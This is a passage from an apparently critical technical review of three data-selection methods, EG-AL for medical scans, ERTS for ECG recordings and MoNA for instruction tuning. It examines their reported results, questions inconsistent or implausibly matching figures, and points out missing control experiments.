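The main table does not include selection by entropy alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists' regions helped the selection. Uddin and colleagues say that both pure settings of $\lambda$ did worse than a mixture, but the values they list are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, none of which is a pure setting. The accuracies at the best values are identical to those in the main table, so they seem to have picked $\lambda$ using the same results that they report, which would bias those results in EG-AL's favor.

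*Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (Wang, Uddin and Santosh, 2026), a companion paper from the same team, includes the missing experimental arms. The team tested the same score under the name xGAL, starting with 200 images and adding 120 in each of four rounds.

| Selection rule (680 images) | BraTS accuracy | VinDr-CXR accuracy |
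|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.0 | 45.5 |
| Entropy only | 72.3 | 48.4 |
| Dice distance only | 71.6 | 49.7 |
| Both | 76.9 | 52.4 |

On BraTS, choosing images by entropy alone, which uses no regions, gave 14 of the 19 points gained over random selection. Adding the Dice distance gained another 4.6 points on BraTS and 4.0 on VinDr-CXR. The combined rule's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.1 points on BraTS and 4.8 on VinDr-CXR. Wang and colleagues don't report standard deviations for the single rules. If the single rules' accuracy varied as much over five runs, the gain from adding the Dice distance is less than twice its standard error on both datasets. That gain may be real, but these runs do not establish it.

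The Dice distance alone did about as well as entropy. The maps and regions together clearly contain some information about which scans are useful, although part of that information could be lesion size.

The two papers are hard to reconcile on this point. Uddin and colleagues report 60% accuracy on BraTS at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 56% at 0.3, both close to random selection. Wang and colleagues report 72% at each extreme of $\lambda$. Moving $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 1 changes the ranking of scans only slightly, so a 12-point jump in accuracy is implausible.

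### Doubts about the figures

There are other signs that the figures have been mixed up. Each paper reports 18 averages for accuracy and AUC in its main results, and 16 of them match to two decimal places. The designs differ in the number of starting images, the number of rounds and the final total, so separate experiments would not produce this agreement. At least one paper probably reports numbers from the other design.

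One of the two averages that differ is the AUC of random selection on BraTS. Uddin and colleagues state that EG-AL improved the AUC by 18.68 points, but in their table EG-AL has 90.00 and random selection 78.32, a difference of 11.68. When describing the learning curve, they give 80.5 for random selection, which would make the gain 9.5. Wang and colleagues report 71.32 for random selection, which is exactly 18.68 below 90.00. The 18.68 figure may therefore come from the companion paper, or the table may contain a wrong digit.

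Wang and colleagues' results also don't support the claim that EG-AL is more stable than random selection. Uddin and colleagues report a smaller standard deviation for EG-AL on every dataset. When Wang and colleagues repeated their BraTS experiment with five seeds, the standard deviation was 4.1 points for the combined score and 1.3 for random selection.

### Whether both arms used the explanation loss

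EG-AL uses the radiologists' regions both to choose images and to train the model, through an explanation loss equal to the Dice distance multiplied by 0.10. Uddin and colleagues compare EG-AL with random selection "under identical conditions" but do not say whether the random arm also used this loss. Wang and colleagues started both arms from the same model, which had been trained with the explanation loss, but they also do not say which loss the random arm used afterwards.

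This matters because the loss alone can raise accuracy substantially. In a separate experiment without active learning, Wang and colleagues trained prototypical networks with and without the loss. With five labelled images per class in each training step, the loss raised accuracy from 56.2% to 76.1% on VinDr-CXR, from 51.0% to 62.1% on SIIM-COVID and from 89.2% to 92.1% on BraTS. The gain on VinDr-CXR is almost three times EG-AL's advantage over random selection on that dataset. With one or three images per class, the loss made little difference on either X-ray dataset and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly.

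If the random arm was trained without the loss, the loss could account for all of the advantage on VinDr-CXR and most of it on SIIM-COVID. It would be a less likely explanation on BraTS, where its effect was small. Wang and colleagues also do not state which loss the entropy-only arm used, so the same ambiguity applies to that arm.

### What the regions cost

EG-AL cannot score a scan until someone has marked the region on it, so Uddin and colleagues assume that regions are available for the whole pool and withhold only the class labels. Active learning is usually meant to save annotators' time, but this setup requires the slower annotation for every scan and saves only the faster one. Drawing a region generally takes longer than naming a disease, and a radiologist who outlines an abnormality has already done much of the work of diagnosing it.

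Pan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Annotation Level on Multisequence MRI Models*, timed a radiologist marking liver tumours on the MRI scans of 50 patients. A full outline took an average of 3.24 minutes per scan, and a box took 1.52 minutes. At the outlining speed, a pool of 5,000 scans would take 270 hours, and the 570 scans that EG-AL finally trains on would take 31. The team had chosen images with clear tumour boundaries, so harder scans may take longer. Video took longer in an ultrasound project described in *Developing Clinical Artificial Intelligence for Obstetric Ultrasound*, where drawing boxes throughout a clip of 20 to 30 seconds took about 40 minutes. That team therefore boxed only one or two clips per participant and labelled whole frames in the others, which was much faster.

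Wang and colleagues acknowledge the requirement and recommend the method for public collections that already have regions. But those collections usually have labels too, so selection saves only computing time, and they say training a complete model takes about two hours on a single graphics card. Their models trained without the 680-image limit reached 92% on BraTS and 76% on VinDr-CXR, compared with 77% and 52% for models trained on the selected subsets. The models without the limit also trained for longer, so the difference is not due to the data alone. Even so, someone who already has the regions and labels has little reason to discard most of them.

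Other methods need less input from experts. In *Active Learning++* (2020), annotators rank the features behind their decisions. The method trains several models and looks for samples on which they disagree, giving more weight to models whose feature rankings agree with the annotator's. In *Why does this query need to be labeled* (2025), labellers set one weight per feature, and these weights adjust the scores of all the unlabelled samples. Both approaches suit data with named features, such as blood pressure or age. They are harder to apply to scans, where the same pixel position can show a tumour in one patient and healthy tissue in another.

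### A test with the missing control

*XAL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by a different group, separates the effect of selection from the effect of training, using text instead of scans. The study trained a language model to classify texts and write a short explanation of each decision. ChatGPT supplied the training explanations, but only for texts that already had labels. For each unlabelled text, the model wrote its own explanation, and the method measured the probability the model assigned to it. XAL favours texts with high entropy and improbable explanations, and it needs no expert input before selection.

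Luo and colleagues compared three methods on six classification tasks, choosing 100 texts per round up to a total of 500. The first selected texts by entropy and trained without explanations. The second also selected by entropy but added XAL's explanation training, and the third was the full XAL method. In averages over nine runs, explanation training improved macro-F1 on most tasks, and XAL's selection rule improved it further. Selecting by the explanation score alone did markedly worse than XAL's combined rule on most tasks.

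This is better evidence than the EG-AL papers provide that an explanation score can add something to entropy. The gains are modest. On a restaurant-review task, XAL reached a macro-F1 of 74.0, against 71.8 for the best of nine standard methods, and some of that difference comes from the explanation training. Unlike a saliency map, XAL's score does not show which parts of the text the model used. An improbable explanation shows that the model is unsure how to justify its answer, which may be another form of uncertainty.

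## Filtering heart recordings by how focused the explanation is (ERTS, 2026)

EG-AL needs a radiologist to mark every scan before selection can start. ERTS (explainability-based reliability training signal) needs no such marks because it measures only how concentrated a Grad-CAM map is, not whether it is concentrated in the right place. Dangeti and colleagues designed it for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The recordings already have labels, so the aim is to save computing and keep the network from learning from noise.

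### Progressive Data Dropout

ERTS builds on Progressive Data Dropout (PDD), a way of training on only part of the data. A network normally processes each sample in two steps. The forward pass computes a prediction, and the backward pass works out how to change the weights. One round through the whole training set is called an epoch. Shriram, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Data Dropout*, skip the backward pass for some of the samples in every epoch except the last, which uses them all. They tested three rules for choosing the samples to keep:

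- Difficulty-based progressive dropout (DBPD) keeps a sample if the network gives its correct class a probability below a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.7$, a sample drops out once the network is at least 70% sure of the right answer, and returns if that confidence falls again.
- Scalar random dropout (SRD) keeps a random share of the data that shrinks by a constant factor each epoch. With a factor of 0.95, about 60% remains after ten epochs.
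- Schedule-matched random dropout (SMRD) keeps as many samples in each epoch as DBPD did in an earlier run, but picks them at random.

The paper measures training compute in effective epochs, the total number of samples that went through a backward pass divided by the size of the training set.

SMRD was meant as a control for DBPD, but it was more accurate in 17 of 18 combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-100, an EfficientNet-B0 network reached 66.3% accuracy after 200 ordinary epochs, 67.2% with DBPD and 71.0% with SMRD. Ordinary training for 35 epochs, which takes the same number of backward passes as SMRD, reached 63.5%. The comparison between DBPD and SMRD is not quite equal, because SMRD used 35 effective epochs and DBPD used 25, although by definition the two should match. Still, dropping samples at random clearly helped, and Shriram and colleagues conclude that the benefit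 comes more from dropping samples than from choosing which ones to drop.

*Adaptive Data Dropout* (Gahir, Patel and Gowda, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, doesn't score samples. It draws a random subset in every epoch and adjusts only the subset's size. The subset shrinks while training accuracy is rising and may grow again when accuracy stalls.

If discarding random samples can improve a network, ERTS, which discards samples with unfocused maps, has to do better than discarding the same number at random.

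### The focus score

In each epoch, ERTS first applies one of the PDD rules to get a set of candidates. It then computes a Grad-CAM map for each candidate and scales the values to lie between 0 and 1. The focus score is the average of the values at or above the map's 90th percentile:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{w \in \Omega} A_w, \qquad \Omega = \{w : A_w \geq Q_{90}(A)\}$$

Here $A_w$ is the map's value at position $w$ and $Q_{90}$ is the 90th percentile. A candidate gets a backward pass only if its score is at least a second threshold, $\phi$. As in PDD, the last epoch uses all the data.

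The formula does not measure focus, because it can score a broad map higher than a narrow one. A map of 100 positions with one value of 1, nine values of 0.1 and 90 zeros scores 1.9/10 = 0.19, since the ten non-zero values form the top tenth. A second map, with one value of 1, 49 values of 0.9 and 50 zeros, has a 90th percentile of 0.9, so all 50 non-zero values count and the score is 45.1/50 = 0.90. The second map covers half the recording but scores almost five times as high as the first, which is concentrated at a single point. Kurtosis, the simplest of IDEAL's scores, reverses the ranking, with about 83 for the narrow map and 1 for the broad one.

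The formula measures how close the top tenth of the map's values come to its peak. A map with a flat patch of ones scores 1 whether the patch covers a tenth of the recording or nine tenths. In a ten-second ECG, the top tenth amounts to one second. If the map marks a single abnormal beat lasting half a second, about half of the averaged values come from outside the beat and lower the score.

Dangeti and colleagues show four pairs of kept and discarded recordings, and the kept ones do have more focused maps. So the code may use a different formula from the printed one.

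The second threshold, $\phi$, has a similar problem. Under the printed rule, raising $\phi$ should discard more samples, because fewer maps reach the higher score. Dangeti and colleagues describe the opposite, with 0.5 as the aggressive setting and 0.9 as the cautious one. They label the value "CAM frac" in the heading of one example plot, which suggests that it is a fraction of the candidates to keep.

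The sample counts also suggest a quota. With DBPD on Georgia 2020, one of the smaller datasets, the filter removed 27% of the candidates at $\phi = 0.5$, 16% at 0.7 and 5% at 0.9. These shares are all about half of $1 - \phi$, perhaps because the quota applied in only some of the epochs. A quota discards the least focused candidates even when every map is good enough to pass a cut-off on the score.

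The filter might remove noisy signals, but it has no obvious way to remove clear signals with wrong labels. ERTS computes the map for the class the network predicts, which for many uncertain samples is not the labelled class. Suppose a clean recording of a heart attack is labelled "normal". The network may predict a heart attack, with a sharply focused map, and give the wrong label a low probability. DBPD would then keep the sample because it is difficult, and ERTS would keep it because its map is focused.

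### The results

The experiments used three public ECG collections (PTB-XL, CPSC 2018 and Georgia 2020) and three convolutional networks (EfficientNetV2-S, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2). PTB-XL, the largest collection, has 21,799 ten-second recordings from 18,869 patients, with diagnoses in five broad classes (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2022, *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*). The table gives the main results for EfficientNetV2-S on PTB-XL.

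| Training method | Macro-F1 | Accuracy (%) | Effective epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.638 | 73.5 | 100.0 |
| DBPD, $\tau = 0.7$ | 0.649 | 75.7 | 21.8 |
| SMRD, $\tau = 0.7$ | 0.655 | 74.7 | 27.4 |
| DBPD with ERTS, $\phi = 0.5$ | 0.592 | 68.8 | 17.8 |
| DBPD with ERTS, $\phi = 0.7$ | 0.642 | 74.1 | 20.6 |
| DBPD with ERTS, $\phi = 0.9$ | 0.659 | 74.8 | 18.9 |
| SMRD with ERTS, $\phi = 0.7$ | 0.651 | 73.7 | 25.9 |

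At its best setting, ERTS raised macro-F1 by 0.0098 over DBPD and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Dangeti and colleagues present the macro-F1 gain as an improvement over the best plain PDD method, but plain SMRD had already reached 0.655, a result they omit from their PTB-XL summary. ERTS beat SMRD by only 0.004, although it needed 31% fewer effective epochs. Adding the filter to SMRD lowered both macro-F1 and accuracy.

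The gains on the other two datasets were also small. On CPSC 2018, the best ERTS setting for EfficientNetV2-S raised macro-F1 from 0.717 to 0.719 and accuracy from 74.7% to 74.8%, while effective epochs fell from 23.8 to 19.4. On Georgia 2020, macro-F1 rose from 0.666 to 0.674 and accuracy from 75.6% to 76.0%, while effective epochs fell from 40.3 to 38.2.

Dangeti and colleagues do not report repeated runs or error bars, so we don't know how much these figures would vary with the random seed. If the PTB-XL test set is a tenth of the collection, as Wagner and colleagues recommend, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the sampling of test recordings alone. Comparisons between the networks are less noisy than that because they share the same test recordings, but variation between training runs adds noise back. The choice of settings also favours ERTS, because the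 summary compares the best setting of each family, apparently judged by the same scores it reports, and on PTB-XL Dangeti and colleagues tried seven settings with the filter and five without.

The saving in computation is smaller than the drop in effective epochs, because DBPD still needs a forward pass on every sample to find the uncertain ones. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass over the full dataset is one unit, an ordinary epoch takes three units and 100 epochs take 300. DBPD at 21.8 effective epochs takes 100 + 2 × 21.8, or about 144 units, and ERTS at 18.9 takes about 138. The filter therefore saves 4% over DBPD instead of 13%, before counting the Grad-CAM maps. Dangeti and colleagues describe the extra computation for the maps as small but give no timings.

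### The drop at the 0.5 setting

With $\phi = 0.5$ on PTB-XL, macro-F1 fell from 0.649 to 0.592 and accuracy fell by almost seven points. Macro-F1 fell similarly with ResNet-18, from 0.654 to 0.603. The paper's explanation is that an aggressive filter discards informative hard samples along with unreliable ones.

The published counts don't support that, because the 0.5 setting removed about as many samples as the others. For EfficientNetV2-S, the filter removed about 240,000 samples over all of training at 0.5, 244,000 at 0.7 and 241,000 at 0.9. The number of samples that got a backward pass was also similar, at 310,000, 324,000 and 329,000 respectively. A 6% difference in the amount of training data is unlikely to lower macro-F1 by seven points.

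Either the counts are wrong, or the settings removed very different samples, or scores vary between training runs by far more than the one-point gain that ERTS claims. On CPSC 2018, where the counts do change with $\phi$ as expected, the 0.5 setting scored only 0.6 points below plain DBPD.

### Figures that separate runs would not produce

Dangeti and colleagues emphasize that ERTS consistently came out ahead, in all nine combinations of dataset and network. But the MobileNetV2 results can't count as separate evidence. The tables give results for both MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 in 44 settings, and in 43 of them MobileNetV2's macro-F1 is 0.969 times ResNet-18's, to within 0.0002. On PTB-XL, for example, ResNet-18 scores 0.6272 with all the data, 0.6539 with DBPD and 0.6624 with ERTS. Multiplying these by 0.969 gives 0.6078, 0.6336 and 0.6419, and MobileNetV2's reported scores are 0.6078, 0.6336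 and 0.6420. The ratio between the two networks' accuracies is also constant, at 0.978, in all 44 settings.

Two networks with different designs, trained from separate random starts, would not keep a fixed ratio to three decimal places across three datasets. Dangeti and colleagues do not mention or explain the pattern.

The sample counts raise a related doubt about ResNet-18. DBPD's count depends on how quickly the network becomes confident, so it should differ between networks. But with $\tau = 0.7$, DBPD used 24.82 effective epochs on CPSC 2018 and 40.32 on Georgia 2020 for both EfficientNetV2-S and ResNet-18. The counts at $\tau = 0.3$ also match to two decimals.

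On the same two datasets, the number of samples the filter kept plus the number it removed equals plain DBPD's total, within rounding. That should not happen if the filtered network was trained separately, because training on different samples changes which ones stay uncertain. On PTB-XL, the two counts add up to 570,000, compared with 380,000 for plain DBPD.

The EfficientNetV2-S results may still be correct. The agreement across networks would otherwise be the best argument that such small gains are real, but it is very weak evidence until someone repeats the experiments.

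### Normal recordings and the class mix

Dangeti and colleagues attribute the gains to what the filter removes. In one analysis on PTB-XL, it discarded 6,446 samples, 3,490 (54%) of them normal recordings, and kept most recordings with heart attacks and other abnormalities. They take this as evidence that the filter removes weak training signals and preserves clinically important ones. They also suggest that normal ECGs produce diffuse maps because they have no abnormality to highlight.

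If a clean, correctly labelled normal recording gets a diffuse explanation map because nothing is wrong with the heart, a low focus score reflects the recording's class more than its reliability. The filter would then change the class mix, which can raise macro-F1 while lowering accuracy.

Normal recordings made up 54% of those removed, compared with probably about 44% of the candidates. Wagner and colleagues count 9,514 normal recordings, or 44% of the collection. At that rate, the training set of about 17,400 would hold some 7,600 of them. Dangeti and colleagues say the confidence rule had removed very few samples in this analysis, so nearly all the training recordings were probably candidates. On that assumption, the filter removed 46% of the normal recordings and 30% of the others, and the normal share fell from 44% to about 38%.

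The result changes if the training set left out recordings with more than one label. *Automated ECG Arrhythmia Classification Using Feature Images with Common Matrix Approach-Based Classifier* reports that 9,069 of the 16,244 single-label recordings are normal, or 56%. If the training set had that share of normal recordings, the filter would have removed them about as often as any others. The size of the training set fits the full collection better, but Dangeti and colleagues do not say how they handled recordings with more than one label.

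The analysis also comes from a poor setting, $\tau = 0.3$ and $\phi = 0.7$, where macro-F1 was only 0.518, compared with 0.638 when training on all the data. At this setting, ERTS raised macro-F1 by 1.9 points over DBPD but lowered accuracy by 2.2. At the best setting, macro-F1 rose by 1.0 and accuracy fell by 0.8. A change in the class mix would produce this pattern. On CPSC 2018 and Georgia 2020, however, macro-F1 and accuracy both rose at the best settings, so the class mix is a less obvious explanation there.

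Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, use a simple model to show that the class mix can matter by itself. Two classes of equal size lie along a line, one centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The cut-off with the fewest errors overall misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Removing half of the narrow class at random, without using any score, moves the best cut-off so that the error is 9.1% in both classes. This helps the wide class but raises the average error over the original mix from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

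Their model also shows that a filter can remove more of the easier class without having this effect. A rule that discarded the most typical samples thinned out the narrow class, but from its middle, away from the boundary, so the cut-off barely moved. Randomly removing as many samples from each class as the rule had did help the harder class. In their experiments on photographs, randomly removing samples to match the class proportions produced by a scoring method often improved accuracy on the weakest classes.

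Selecting data by score often changes the class mix. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) found that random pruning preserved the class balance of the ImageNet photographs, but every pruning score it tested made the classes less balanced, whether the pruning kept easy or hard images.

Removing examples from common classes does not always raise F1, though. *CLIMB* (2025), a benchmark on tabular data, found that random removal from the majority class tended to lower F1 when that class was more than 50 times as large as the minority, because false alarms became too frequent. In PTB-XL, the largest class is only 3.6 times the size of the smallest. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) found a similar trade-off on image datasets, where resampling to even out recall across classes widened the differences in precision.

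Dangeti and colleagues report neither precision nor recall for each class, which would help to identify the cause. If recall rose for the diseases while their precision fell, the cause would likely be the class mix. If both rose, the filter would have selected better recordings.

The paper also lacks the most important control, which is to discard the same number of candidates at random, ideally matching the number the filter removed from each class. The CPSC 2018 results show why this control is needed. Plain SMRD scored 0.710 with 31.2 effective epochs and 0.717 with 23.8, so a smaller random set was better by 0.7 points. Adding ERTS cut the effective epochs further, to 19.4, and gained another 0.2 points, but random removal might have done the same.

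### What a focused map tells us about a sample

ERTS assumes that focus carries information beyond the network's confidence. The relevant evidence is the filter's gain over DBPD, which already uses confidence. This evidence would be stronger if the filter also beat a slightly different confidence threshold. Dangeti and colleagues argue that focus must carry extra information because the filter also improved SMRD and SRD in many settings. But those rules don't use confidence, so focus would add information to them even if it were just another measure of confidence.

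Focused explanations and confident predictions probably overlap. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes Grad-CAM and attention maps from two networks that classify brain tumours. The maps sat on the tumour when predictions were confident and correct, but tended to scatter or fall outside it when predictions were wrong, and these same cases had high entropy. This comes from looking at the maps, not from a measured correlation. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) gives some reason to doubt the overlap. It averaged saliency maps over correct and incorrect predictions and found a clear difference on synthetic images but none on real ones, though averaging could hide differences between individual maps.

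Focus may also depend on how far training has progressed. Jia, Frank and colleagues, in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, compared saliency maps with regions that people had marked in photographs of birds and trees. Across seven networks, the more accurate ones tended to have maps that agreed more closely with the marked regions, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.79 depending on the dataset and the saliency method. This agreement also improved along with accuracy as each network trained. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (2026) measured concentration instead, and found over 450 training runs on ImageNet that longer training was associated with more concentrated saliency maps, as shown by their lower entropy.

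Discarding samples with diffuse maps early in training could therefore withhold the patterns the network has yet to learn, at least until the final epoch. ERTS depends on the claim that, for one network at one point in training, a sample with a focused map is more useful than a sample with a diffuse one, and none of these correlations across networks shows that.

Jia and colleagues used explanations more modestly, to choose between versions of a network saved at different points in training. For six of the seven networks, choosing by a mixture of accuracy and map quality on a small validation set gave better test accuracy than choosing by accuracy alone, though by less than one point. Choosing by map quality alone was usually worse.

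Grad-CAM is also a weak basis for judging ECG networks. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) found in *Signal or noise?* that disturbing the 30% of each recording that Grad-CAM ranked highest left the AUC at 0.92, while disturbing the 30% that another saliency method ranked highest lowered it to about 0.50.

PTB-XL can be used to check directly whether the filter removes unreliable recordings. Its records include notes on static noise, bursts of noise, baseline drift and electrode problems, and many diagnoses come with a likelihood. If ERTS works as intended, the discarded recordings should have more of these defects, or less certain diagnoses, than kept recordings of the same class. Dangeti and colleagues did not make this comparison, though they acknowledge that experts would need to review the discarded samples to tell whether they are noisy, ambiguous or simply difficult.

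## Matching instruction data to a task through sparse features (MoNA, 2025)

MoNA (monosemantic neuronal activation-based data selection) rates text samples by their resemblance to a task, whereas the saliency scores for X-rays, scans and heart recordings rate each sample by itself. Ma and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2025. It selects data for instruction tuning, in which a language model trains further on instructions paired with good answers. Public collections hold up to a million such pairs on all kinds of subjects, while someone who wants a model for school maths may have only a hundred examples of the problems it will face.

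Search formulas can match texts by shared words, and embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, can match them by meaning. Ma and colleagues argue that both overlook how a language model processes a text. They assume that similar training samples activate similar units in a model, an idea borrowed from neuroscience, where a photo of a person and the person's name activate similar neurons.

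### From features to a ranking

MoNA ranks the pool in five steps.

1. Run every candidate and every target example through LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and record the activations of each token at the second-to-last layer.
2. Convert each token's activations into SAE features and keep only the 192 largest. The SAE is EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, which has 32 features for each of the layer's 4,096 activations, or 131,072 in total.
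3. Average the features over the tokens of each sample. This gives one vector $z$ per sample.
4. Average the vectors of the target examples into a single prototype $t$.
5. Compute the generalised Jaccard similarity between each candidate and the prototype, and keep the top 5% of the pool.

The similarity divides the overlap of the two vectors by their combined extent:

$$J(z,t) = \frac{\sum_i \min(z_i, t_i)}{\sum_i \max(z_i, t_i)}$$

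Suppose there are only four features. A candidate has the values (3, 1, 0, 1) and the prototype has (2, 2, 1, 0). The smaller values in each position are 2, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 3. The larger values are 3, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 7. The similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Identical vectors score 1, and vectors with no active features in common score 0.

Unlike cosine similarity, the Jaccard measure depends on the size of the vectors as well as their direction. If the candidate's values double to (6, 2, 0, 2), the Jaccard similarity falls to 4/11, or 0.36, while the cosine stays at 0.80. Adding up the features over a text's tokens would therefore change the score of a text that merely repeats itself, and averaging them avoids this.

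The ranking depends on the target, so each benchmark gets its own subset and its own fine-tuned model.

### The results

Ma and colleagues used two candidate pools. OpenHermes-2.5 has about a million samples, so 5% is around 50,000. The smaller pool has 270,000 samples, including some from older academic datasets and conversations written by people. They tested models trained on OpenHermes with MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school maths), BBH (reasoning), MBPP (short programs) and GPQA (graduate-level science). For the smaller pool, they used MMLU, BBH and TydiQA, which has questions in several languages.

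The rival methods included BM25, a search formula that gives extra weight to rare shared words. DSIR (data selection via importance resampling) counts words and short phrases and favours texts that are more typical of the target than of the pool. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) describe LESS, an influence method, in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. LESS compares the gradient of each target example with the weight update that a candidate would cause, and averages their cosine similarity over several checkpoints. A candidate's score is its highest similarity to any target example. LESS needs a forward and a backward pass over the whole pool, while MoNA needs only a forward pass.

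The table gives the average benchmark score for each model and pool, in percent.

| Training data | LLaMA-3.1-8B, OpenHermes | LLaMA-3.1-8B, smaller pool | OLMo-7B, OpenHermes | OLMo-7B, smaller pool | LLaMA-2-13B, OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 51.68 | 66.55 | 22.74 | 30.02 | 36.69 |
| Full pool | 54.23 | 67.19 | 32.62 | 33.87 | 45.64 |
| Random 5% | 52.69 | 66.08 | 26.26 | 30.45 | 41.72 |
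| BM25 | 54.46 | 65.41 | 31.99 | 33.03 | 46.18 |
| LESS | 54.70 | 65.10 | 30.57 | 33.49 | 42.65 |
| DSIR | 54.74 | 64.35 | 29.29 | 31.89 | 44.04 |
| MoNA | 55.75 | 67.20 | 32.42 | 34.71 | 46.65 |

MoNA beat random selection in every column, by 1.1 to 6.2 points. It also beat every other selector, including four that the table leaves out, but its lead over the best of them was only 0.4 to 1.8 points. Ma and colleagues averaged random selection over three seeds and give single figures without error bars for the rest. Given the number of test questions they list, the five-benchmark average for LLaMA-3.1-8B has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A one-point lead over DSIR is weak evidence on its own, even with all the methods answering the same questions, but coming first in all five columns is better evidence.

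Most of MoNA's gain over random selection for LLaMA-3.1-8B on OpenHermes came from school maths. MoNA raised GSM8K from 58.7 to 67.9, while the average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.5 points. DSIR, which only counts words and phrases, reached 66.9. It achieved nearly 90% of the maths gain without using the model's activations, presumably because it also found the maths problems in the pool. A random subset drawn only from the maths samples would show how much of the gain comes from subject matter alone, as a random subset with matched classes would for the heart recordings.

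On the smaller pool, LLaMA-3.1-8B did no better when trained on the 5% of the data that MoNA selected than when trained on all of it. Random selection left the model slightly worse than no tuning, and all the rival selectors did worse than random selection. MoNA beat random selection by 1.1 points, almost entirely because of TydiQA. On BBH, random selection was slightly ahead.

MoNA's lead also depended on the budget. With 10% of the smaller pool, MoNA averaged 66.2 and random selection 65.9. With 1%, MoNA averaged 62.7 and random selection 44.8, but even MoNA's subset made the model worse than it was before tuning. The model tuned on a random 1% scored 6.8 on BBH, down from 63.1 before tuning. It probably stopped giving answers in the expected format, since so little tuning is unlikely to have destroyed its reasoning.

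For the other two models, OLMo-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, BM25 came within half a point of MoNA on OpenHermes. Choosing data for the task helped both models, but word matching alone was enough to get most of the benefit.

### Whether closer samples are better samples

MoNA assumes that the samples closest to the target are the best ones to train on. To check this, Ma and colleagues compared the most similar samples with the most dissimilar ones. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 66.3 on three benchmarks after training on the similar samples, 62.1 after training on randomly selected ones, and 52.5 after training on the dissimilar ones. This difference between the two ends of the ranking does not show that the order matters among samples that are already on topic, where most of the choices lie.

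To test other representations in more detail, Nayak and colleagues ranked a pool by distance from the target, divided it into ten bands, and trained LLaMA-2-7B on 500 samples from each. With LESS, bands closer to the target reliably gave a lower loss on the target examples. With averaged activations or sentence embeddings, distance predicted loss poorly, and the most distant band sometimes gave the lowest loss.

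However, lower loss did not always mean better answers. In the closest band, sentence embeddings gave a much higher loss than LESS but better test scores on four of five tasks. This partly supports Ma and colleagues' objection to influence methods. Repeating the ten-band experiment with MoNA's similarity would be a useful test.

Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate 100 samples selected by each method from 1 to 10 for their usefulness to the target task. For GSM8K, MoNA's samples averaged 4.4 and those from LESS averaged 1.6. In a separate test with 122 physics questions, MoNA retrieved the knowledge needed for 81.2%, compared with 78.7% for a method using ordinary text embeddings, a difference of three questions.

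### How much the sparse features add

The basic test for MoNA is a comparison with the same method run on raw activations. On the smaller pool, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 67.2 with SAE features, 66.0 with raw neurons, and 66.1 with random selection, so using raw neurons gave no improvement over random selection.

The comparison disadvantages the neurons more than it appears to. For each token, Ma and colleagues kept the 192 most active of the layer's 14,336 neurons, to match the 192 SAE features. The SAE was trained to pack as much information as possible into a few features, but the neurons were not, so cutting them to 192 may have discarded much of the information they carried.

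Another row reports a result of 65.2 without the SAE, using the layer's full activation vector. All its scores match those of a baseline in the main results that compares LLaMA-3-8B activations by cosine similarity, so it appears to be the same run. If so, it differs from MoNA in both the representation and the similarity measure.

MoNA's advantage depends on using sparse features together with the Jaccard measure. On OpenHermes, SAE features averaged 66.3 over MMLU, GSM8K and BBH with Jaccard but only 63.8 with cosine, slightly below the 64.3 that the full activation vectors averaged with cosine. The Jaccard measure doesn't suit raw activations because many of them are negative.

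Ma and colleagues attribute the poor cosine result to the large number of dimensions. It may also be because cosine multiplies values together, so a few very active features dominate it. If the prototype is (10, 1, 1, 1), a candidate with (10, 0, 0, 0) lacks three of the four features but still has a cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with a Jaccard similarity of 0.77. Features that respond to almost any text would dominate cosine similarity in this way, and the Jaccard measure limits their influence.

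*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a toolkit paper, records only whether each SAE feature is present in a document and compares documents by Jaccard similarity. The resulting clusters were about as accurate as those from ordinary embeddings, which gives no reason to expect SAE features to be better at finding similar texts.

Studies of selection without an SAE have had mixed results. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes a method that finds the most influential raw neurons for each text and matches them with those of target examples. It beat random sampling by an average of 4.9% across six benchmarks, though this was in pretraining, the much longer first stage of training. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports that reducing the dimensions of ordinary embeddings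 raised scores by about 1.4 to 1.5 points over a method that uses a model's last hidden layer directly. That gain is close to the 1.25-point difference between SAE features and raw neurons in MoNA's test.

Le (2026), in *Support or Magnitude?*, found less benefit from using activations to select data. The study, which did not test MoNA, compared six selection methods on three small language models and five benchmarks, each time choosing 30,000 samples from about 100,000. NAIT, which matches a sample's activations to directions derived from target examples, had an average rank of 3.4 (1 is best), worse than random selection's 2.7.

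### Layer, sparsity and length

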